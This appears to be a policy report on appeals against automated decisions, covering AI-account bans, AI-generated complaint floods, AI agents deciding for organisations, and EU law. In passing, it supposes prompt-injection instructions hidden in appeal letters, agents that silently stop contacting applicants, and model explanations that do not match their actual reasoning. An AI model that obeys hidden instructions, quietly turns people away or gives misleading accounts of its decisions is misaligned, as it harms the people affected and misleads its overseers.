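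In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 687,241 American consumer finance complaints and estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text by late 2024. The share was higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%, compared with 17.4% elsewhere) but lower outside highly urban areas (10.9%, compared with 18.2%). The education figures count somewhat against the fear that only educated people would benefit from AI, but both comparisons are between areas, not individuals. Liang and colleagues also did not measure whether the complaints succeeded or whether people would have complained without AI.

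There is also evidence of overload. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 instances in which AI use had reportedly increased the number or complexity of requests to government. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them. Some German social courts largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. The researchers included only surges that somebody had linked to AI, and they do not claim to have shown that AI caused them.

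Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the backlog in Britain's employment tribunals grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March, and that judges warned AI was adding to the volume and complexity of submissions. But judges call the evidence on complexity anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) notes that a rising caseload can also be a sign of better access.

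AI can help one person argue a complaint but slow down everyone else's. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service estimated from a small sample that AI had contributed to up to 35% of people's responses to its initial assessments, Regulation Tomorrow reports. It thought AI might have helped some of them argue more clearly, but said caseworkers could spend a disproportionate amount of time checking the content. Some complaints cite laws that don't exist, according to Lipson's *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*.

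The two-group example shows how equality can increase while results get worse. Suppose AI tools double the number of group B's errors that reach the review queue, from 70 to 140, and quadruple the appeals against correct decisions in both groups. The queue now holds about 3,000 appeals, but reviewers can take only 1,000. If the organisation picks among them at random, reviewers see 143 errors, 96 in group A and 47 in group B. Group B's share of the errors reviewed rises from a fifth to a third, but fewer of its errors reach a reviewer than before.

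### Limits, fees and automated replies

Governments can respond to such a surge by reducing demand or by adding capacity. Schmitz and colleagues conclude from past surges that either can work, but that fees and other obstacles are much quicker to introduce than new capacity and often make access less equal. The Australian government, for example, has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones.

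Limits on the number of appeals do little about long or complicated ones. They can also restrict people with many genuine grievances, and the DSA's suspensions for unfounded complaints already carry this risk. Rejecting appeals because AI wrote them would be worse, since it would penalise the people who most needed help with writing. The Korea Times (2026) reports that South Korean insurers can't simply dismiss complaints because AI wrote them.

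Some organisations use AI to respond to complaints written with AI. Local Government Lawyer reports that about 40 British schools use an AI-assisted platform to log and manage complaints, and that AI tools help draft the replies. Using AI to sort letters and find the relevant documents could give reviewers more time for each case, but if staff only send the reply that the software writes, no human has reviewed the case.

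A short form with a length limit would be a better first response than a fee. It could ask which fact is wrong, what the correct fact is and how the organisation can check it. People could still use a chatbot to fill it in, but they could no longer gain an advantage or take up hours of a reviewer's time by sending 20 pages of legal argument. If the organisation also uses software to set aside appeals it classes as hopeless, reviewers should read a random sample of them, and the organisation should publish how many in the sample were justified.

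## Designing human review for advanced AI systems

AI companies run their own appeals desks because they close accounts that seem to break their rules. Some people who lose their accounts depend on them for work. A few companies publish figures on the appeals that follow, while organisations that use AI to decide about job applicants or claimants have published almost nothing comparable.

### Banned accounts

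Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the fullest counts. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The table's figures for the two half-years in between come from Anthropic's August 2025 update and *Public Data. Public Sources*, a No AI Lockout campaign page that copies the company's numbers.

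| | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

In the latest half-year, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason, but it may have banned more people by mistake, become more generous on appeal, or undone one large batch of errors. The new reversal rate is still well below the roughly 30% that online platforms in the EU have reported since the DSA began to apply.

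If all 42,000 reversals were correct, at least 42,000 bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total number of wrong bans would be about 1.2 million. That is probably far too high, because many banned accounts may be fakes opened in bulk that nobody would defend. Fakes would also lower the appeal rate, so genuine customers may appeal far more than 3.5% of their bans. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by country, language or subscription, so readers can't tell from them who appeals.

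A banned user can appeal by logging in and filling out a form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. The page gives no deadline for an answer. Users banned for breaking Anthropic's usage policy can still log in to export their data, so they need not lose their past work.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests and child safety reports, but no worldwide count of closed accounts, appeals or reversals. Complaints from EU users go into separate data files. Comparable counts for other companies' assistants are hard to find.

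OpenAI has also become vaguer about who reads an appeal. Its EU report for 2024 said that a human agent reviewed appeals against closed accounts. Its *Transparency & content moderation* page, last updated in May 2026, says only that the company "may reassess" its decision, and warns that misusing the complaints process can itself lead to action. OpenAI may still have people read every appeal, but it no longer promises this on the page where users learn how to file one.

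Users' complaints suggest why the promise matters. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) described a wave of complaints in November from people who had lost ChatGPT accounts, including subscribers who paid $200 a month. OpenAI told one of them that his account was linked to another it had already closed. He denied having had a second account and appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company can ban a user's other accounts after a serious violation, so an innocent person could also lose an account because of a false match.

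A refusal that arrives within an hour doesn't prove that software decided the appeal, because a person can read a short file in that time. A standard letter doesn't prove it either. *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a refusal from "AI-assisted support", which could mean that a person used AI to write it. These reports are unverified and come from people angry enough to post. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating in each refusal whether a person had read the appeal.

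### Safety filters, age checks and restricted models

Safety filters can mistake legitimate work for an attack. In another forum post, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter says he lost his account after pasting in the CVs of applicants for jobs that involve breaking into computer systems with permission. His appeal also failed. If his account is accurate, a reviewer who opened the conversation and read one sentence of explanation could have recognised the mistake. No published figures show how often this happens, or whether it happens more in some languages or occupations.

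Age and identity checks raise a different difficulty because the user has to supply proof. According to OpenAI's help pages, customers in Italy have 60 days to complete an age check, after which the company disables the account until they do. The check is easy for an adult with a passport and a working camera, but harder for someone whose documents have expired, and a reviewer can't help that person unless the rules allow other evidence. OpenAI doesn't report how many adults fail these checks.

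There are also no figures on whether business customers get better access to a person than consumers do. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a firm says OpenAI closed the account it used to run three small demonstrations on its website. The firm suspected that someone had stolen its access key. After losing its appeal, it asked on the public forum for a human to look again, just as individual users do. One firm's experience is weak evidence about large customers, who may have a named contact. Paying more does not reliably get a customer access to a person, as some subscribers to paid support on social media also found.

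AI companies also reserve some less restricted tools for people or organisations they have approved. One user in the November reports belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work and protected his account with a physical security key, but he says OpenAI still closed it. The counts that OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't show how many applicants they turn away from such programmes or whether those applicants can appeal. If approval depends on a company registration or an employer's reference, self-employed researchers will find it harder to get in, and a refusal will limit what they can do for clients.

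### Agents that decide for employers, insurers and governments

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading a file, asking for documents and deciding what to do next. An agent that handles claims or job applications can turn people away without producing a recognizable decision. An employer's agent might interview 500 applicants and stop writing to 450 of them. An insurer's agent might keep asking for one more document until the patient gives up. A tenant might ask the council's agent about help with her rent, hear that she doesn't qualify, and never apply.

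An organisation that uses AI agents should record three outcomes as adverse decisions, in addition to refusals: cases that closed because the person stopped replying, applicants whom the agent stopped contacting, and people whom it told not to apply. A log of refusals would omit all of these people, so the first step in the correction rate, the right to a review, would fail for them before anyone measured it. Article 22 of the GDPR may already cover some of these outcomes when no human was involved, but only if somebody can show what the agent did.

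Agents could make review easier by recording every question they ask and every document they open, whereas a caseworker may remember little about a case from months earlier. The reviewer should work from that record. A language model can also write a fluent explanation of its decision, but the explanation may not match what produced the result.

A shared agent can repeat its mistakes across organisations. If ten employers rent the same recruitment agent and it misreads a foreign qualification, the applicant may receive ten refusals. A successful appeal to one employer would leave the other nine in place. American credit bureaus have a system that sends a lender's correction to every bureau the lender reports to. The suppliers of these agents would need a similar system.

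Public data on appeals against decisions by agents of this kind are lacking. The older disputes over nH Predict and Michigan's fraud software are the closest comparisons, but those programs did far less of the work than an agent can.

### When AI decides the first appeal

Organisations with more appeals than their reviewers can handle will be tempted to let AI decide first appeals and offer human review only to people who appeal again. Like HMRC's payroll check, the first stage can still correct errors, though it isn't human review. An AI system can also ask the appellant what went wrong, at any hour and in many languages, and check the answer.

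The main cost is the extra step before a human. Of the wrong decisions that people appeal, the share that gets corrected is

share corrected = a + (1 − a) × q × h

where a is the share that the AI corrects, q is the share of the remaining people who appeal again, and h is the share of their cases that human reviewers correct.

Suppose human reviewers would correct 75% of wrong decisions if every appeal went straight to them. If AI decides appeals first, suppose it corrects half of the wrong decisions, and reviewers correct 60% of the remaining ones that reach them, since these tend to be harder. If a fifth of the people the AI refused appeal again, the two stages together correct 56% of wrong decisions. More than 83% would have to appeal again for the two stages to do as well as reviewers alone. Requiring a second appeal also favours persistent people. A group in which half appeal again would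 have 65% of its errors corrected, compared with 53% for a group in which a tenth do.

If the organisation instead forwards every refusal to a human automatically, as Medicare Advantage plans must do after their own first appeal, the total rises to 80% and no longer depends on whether people keep appealing. But most appeals may be against correct decisions, so forwarding them all could require nearly as many reviewers as having no AI stage.

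An AI stage also looks better when reviewers are scarce. If they have time for only half of the appeals, sending them every appeal corrects 37.5% of the errors, compared with 56% for the two stages. A sensible compromise would send reviewers the refusals with the largest losses and a random sample of the rest, and let anyone else reach a human with one click instead of a new form.

The AI that hears the appeal may also share the blind spots of the one that made the decision. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that Claude models detect violations of the company's usage policy. The company doesn't say whether it uses them on appeals. If a company used closely related models for both jobs, a phrase that misled the first could easily mislead the second. A skilled appellant could also hide instructions to the model in a letter, which most people wouldn't know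 how to do. To find out whether such a system works, the organisation could send a random tenth of appeals straight to people and compare the results with those of the appeals heard by AI.

### What the EU AI Act gives the affected person

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on companies and agencies. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those with uses listed in Annex III. That list includes uses in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits, but not closing someone's chatbot account.

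| Article | Who must act | What the affected person gets | Applies to Annex III systems from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The company that supplies the system | Nothing to claim directly, but overseers must be able to override the output | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The organisation that uses it | Notice that a high-risk system is involved, and a trained overseer with authority | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The organisation that uses it | An explanation, on request | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is uncertain |

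Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July through the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the pending proposal on Article 22 of the GDPR. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, the two articles will apply from 2 August 2028.

Of the three, only Article 86 gives an individual something to demand. RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the wording. The article covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if the software did not decide alone,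 so a bank customer whose loan officer relied on a score could use Article 86 even where Article 22 of the GDPR didn't help her.

But Article 86 does not entitle her to have a human reconsider the case. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisations that campaigned for the right, says the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision. They would still have to bring that challenge under another law. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15*, a law firm's guide, adds that Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides a right to explanation, and excludes systems that run critical infrastructure.

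It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus did not change it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed other articles by name and would have named Article 86 if they had meant to postpone it.

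Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was already in use before the rules start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that limit applies to Article 86 too. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the Act for years, even when new customers buy the same model later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes. An organisation that designs an appeals process now can't rely on the Act to cover what the process leaves out.

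### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the company has four months to meet the additional duties, so they start to apply in January 2027. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports 185.6 million monthly ChatGPT search users in the EU, about four times the 45 million threshold.

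None of the additional duties gives users a new right of appeal. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists them as risk assessments, independent audits, data for researchers and similar obligations in Articles 33 to 43. Articles 20 and 21 give users of online platforms that publish what users post the right to complain internally and to go to an outside dispute body. These rights plausibly apply to OpenAI's public catalogue of customised chatbots and to its forum. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI accepts that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but doesn't say which. Someone who loses a private ChatGPT account may therefore have no right to complain under the DSA.

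Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function and leaves the status of ordinary chat unsettled. They think the risk assessment may have to cover chat as a "related system". Even if it does, a risk assessment helps users as a group without reopening anyone's case. Peers writes that the courts haven't yet clarified whether individuals can sue over DSA breaches. Outside review isn't readily available either. Appeals Centre Europe hears disputes about six social media services but no AI assistants.

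The designation could still improve appeals indirectly. Approved researchers will be able to request data on systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and might ask for complaint outcomes by language. Auditors may also look at complaints. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* found that auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation rules, particularly complaint handling, than on any others.

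Article 12 of the DSA, which already applied before the designation, requires every online service to offer users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's official contact point for EU users is an AI chat. OpenAI also lists an American toll-free number, which may satisfy the rule if a person answers. The page with these contact details asks for messages in English and says that OpenAI replies in English, but that request may be meant for government authorities, since it follows their contact details.

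### Which cases go to a human unasked, and what that costs

Because the law leaves so much open, whoever designs the process makes most of the choices about human review. The first is which cases a person should see even if no one appeals. Cases with the most serious losses are the obvious candidates, along with a small random sample.

The best evidence for reviewing decisions that nobody appealed comes from Michigan, where about 70% of the unappealed fraud findings were wrong. Most systems are surely more accurate than Michigan's, so these reviews will usually find fewer errors.

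Suppose an agency makes one million adverse decisions a year, and reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of 2% of them. That is 20,000 reviews, which take about 6,700 hours. The table also shows what happens if the agency reviews 10%, or if AI halves the review time by collecting the documents and marking the disputed facts. It assumes that a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year on cases and costs £30 an hour, including overheads.

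| Share reviewed | Minutes per case | Hours | Full-time reviewers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 6,700 | 4 | £200,000 |
| 2%, AI prepares the file | 10 | 3,300 | 2 | £100,000 |
| 10% | 20 | 33,300 | 21 | £1 million |
| 10%, AI prepares the file | 10 | 16,700 | 10 | £500,000 |

Reviewing 2% therefore costs 20p for each adverse decision, and reviewing 10% costs £1. Software, training and interpreters would add to this. The ten-minute figure is an assumption, so an organisation should time its own staff before relying on it.

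The number of errors the agency corrects for its money depends on which cases it reviews. If one decision in ten is wrong and the 20,000 cases are chosen at random, about 2,000 of them will be wrong. Reviewers with group A's 75% success rate would correct 1,500, at £133 each. If half of the 20,000 cases were wrong, because people had appealed with good reason, the same reviewers would correct 7,500, at £27 each, leaving 92,500 of the 100,000 errors uncorrected.

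Having AI prepare case files lets the same staff review twice as many cases. That gain disappears if the share of errors they catch falls by half, from 75% to 37.5%. This could happen if the AI leaves out a crucial page or writes a summary that makes the refusal look obviously correct. The agency can check for this by giving reviewers the full, unprepared file in a random 5% of cases, which adds about 170 hours of work for 20,000 reviews.

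By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would have taken about 133,000 hours at 20 minutes each, or the work of roughly 165 reviewers for the whole half-year. At two minutes each, 17 reviewers could have handled them. Anthropic doesn't publish how many reviewers it has or how long they spend on each appeal. Many of the appeals may have come from obvious spammers and needed only a moment. If so, a simple sorting step would leave reviewers more time for the rest.

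Critics can fairly object that mandatory review will lead staff to approve whatever the software proposes. It also takes reviewers away from people who have asked for help. Both are good reasons to begin with a small category of very serious decisions, test reviewers on cases with known errors, and expand the category only if they catch enough of the errors.

### One standard of review, and what payment may buy

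The next choice is whether everyone gets the same kind of review. Under a common standard, any reviewer could see the whole file, accept new evidence and change the result, no matter who appealed. Cross-check is the clearest evidence of what happens without such a standard.

Extending the better treatment to everyone takes more review time. If 1,000 favoured customers now get 20 minutes each and 19,000 others get five, giving everyone 20 minutes would raise the total from about 1,900 hours to 6,700. Giving everyone the average of just under six minutes would keep the total the same, but would leave too little time for difficult cases.

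Some cases need more review time than others, however, because a journalist who attracts false reports needs more protection than someone with a duplicate bill. The organisation can allow for this by publishing a list of case types that get extra time, such as coordinated false reports or disputed identity. The amount an account spends should not qualify a case for extra time.

An organisation may reasonably charge for faster review if the fees keep the free wait from growing and the same reviewers handle both queues. These conditions mean forgoing some income, because the organisation can no longer let the free service deteriorate until people pay. A benefits agency shouldn't charge for speed at all, since its claimants can't go elsewhere. Some claimants urgently need an answer and would gladly pay for it, which is the best argument against that ban. The agency can instead let them request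 a faster decision on grounds of hardship, and ask a few of them, chosen at random, for proof.

AI companies face an additional problem because many of their users already pay by subscription. AnthropicWHAT's *Users report Claude account suspensions after payment, with charges still applied* quotes Claude users who say that Anthropic took their money after suspending them and that they could not reach a person through its support bot. Their claims are unverified, but a company could easily rule out the problem by stopping charges on the day it suspends an account. Losing that revenue would also give it a reason to decide paying customers' appeals quickly, so the free queue would need its own published time limit.

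### Helpers and languages

Some people will not appeal however simple the form is. Mireia Yurrita Semperena's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025), found in interviews about the detection of illegal holiday rentals that people's ability to contest a decision depended on the officials and third parties they dealt with. The families near Chennai and the tenants in Boston also relied on other people. The evidence that helpers lead to more corrections is weaker, and the Massachusetts trial found no clear benefit once a case had begun.

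Helpers are also an expensive way to find errors. Suppose an independent charity telephones 10,000 people from group B after a refusal. At 30 minutes per call and the same £30 an hour, this costs £150,000. About 1,000 of these people received a wrong decision, and 100 of them would normally appeal. If the calls raise that to 400 and the other steps stay the same, reviewers correct 126 more errors, at roughly £1,200 each before the cost of the reviews. Reviewing the same 10,000 files without calling anyone would cost £100,000 and correct up to 600 errors, at best £167 each.

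That comparison makes the file review look better than it is, because it assumes that errors are visible in the file, and the error in Cerys's case was not. Helpers are most useful where only the person has the missing fact, and an organisation can use its random sample to learn where that happens. A helper whose budget comes from the agency may avoid awkward cases, so the money should go through a body that the agency can't overrule.

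Language support used to be costly, but AI translation has made it much cheaper to accept appeals in any language. There is some evidence that automated moderation has also improved outside English. In its 2024 report, OpenAI said that a new version of its moderation model did better than the old one in 98% of the languages tested, and that its performance in Spanish, Polish, Vietnamese and some other languages exceeded the old model's in English. OpenAI did not say how far performance in those languages still trailed the new model's performance in English. Grimbly's tests in African languages show that the gap can remain very wide.

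Translation errors can be hard to notice because the text still reads fluently. If "I stopped receiving wages" is translated as "I stopped working", the reviewer may refuse the claim without suspecting a mistake. The organisation should keep the original text, tell the appellant that software translated it, and have bilingual reviewers re-decide a few hundred cases per language. For languages with few speakers, that sample might include nearly every appeal, and the cost per case would be high.

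### Correcting everyone affected

When reviewers find an error that probably affected other people, the organisation should reopen all of those people's cases. Ending Robodebt corrected far more wrong decisions at once than individual appeals had.

AI companies can correct mistaken suspensions in bulk quickly because they control the accounts. After OpenAI mistakenly suspended a large number of users in 2026, it reported that it had resolved the problem for the affected accounts. But someone replying in the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* told one user that accounts still closed probably needed individual review, and that the company might have processed his appeal before the general fix. If so, appealing early left him worse off than waiting would have. A bulk correction should include people who have already appealed and lost.

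Organisations sometimes resist reversing every decision made under a faulty rule, because doing so also benefits people they had refused correctly. In a benefits system, this costs money, and at an AI company it could restore access to someone who was using the model for fraud. The organisation can avoid most of these problems by deciding the cases again without the rule. A person should check each case where wrongly restoring access could be dangerous. Refunds are usually the largest expense, but they are a poor reason not to correct the decisions, since the organisation had no right to the money.

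### Publishing figures by group

Finally, the organisation has to decide what to publish. At a minimum, outsiders need the number of adverse decisions, appeals, human reviews and reversals, and the estimated number of uncorrected errors, for each group the organisation can identify. An AI company already knows each account's country, language setting and subscription, so it could break down its current totals by these categories with very little extra work.

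Measuring income and education requires interviews. The two-group sample described earlier would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a quarter of the time needed to review 2% of a million decisions.

A new Article 4a in the amended AI Act lets suppliers and users of AI systems process data on ethnicity and health when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data will do. But they must delete the data afterwards and may not let other parties see it, which seems to rule out giving it to an outside auditor. The article concerns bias in AI systems, so it may not cover a gap that arises because one group appeals less. An organisation that wants to study that gap would be safer asking people for explicit consent.

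There is little evidence that publishing figures makes an organisation correct more errors. It does let outsiders notice when the numbers can't be right, such as TikTok's apparent correction rate of 115%. Companies can also manipulate their figures. If a company bans people carelessly but restores them as soon as they complain, it will report an excellent reversal rate, while people who never complain stay banned. Companies should therefore report uncorrected errors first, and someone outside the company should choose the sample of decisions used to estimate them.
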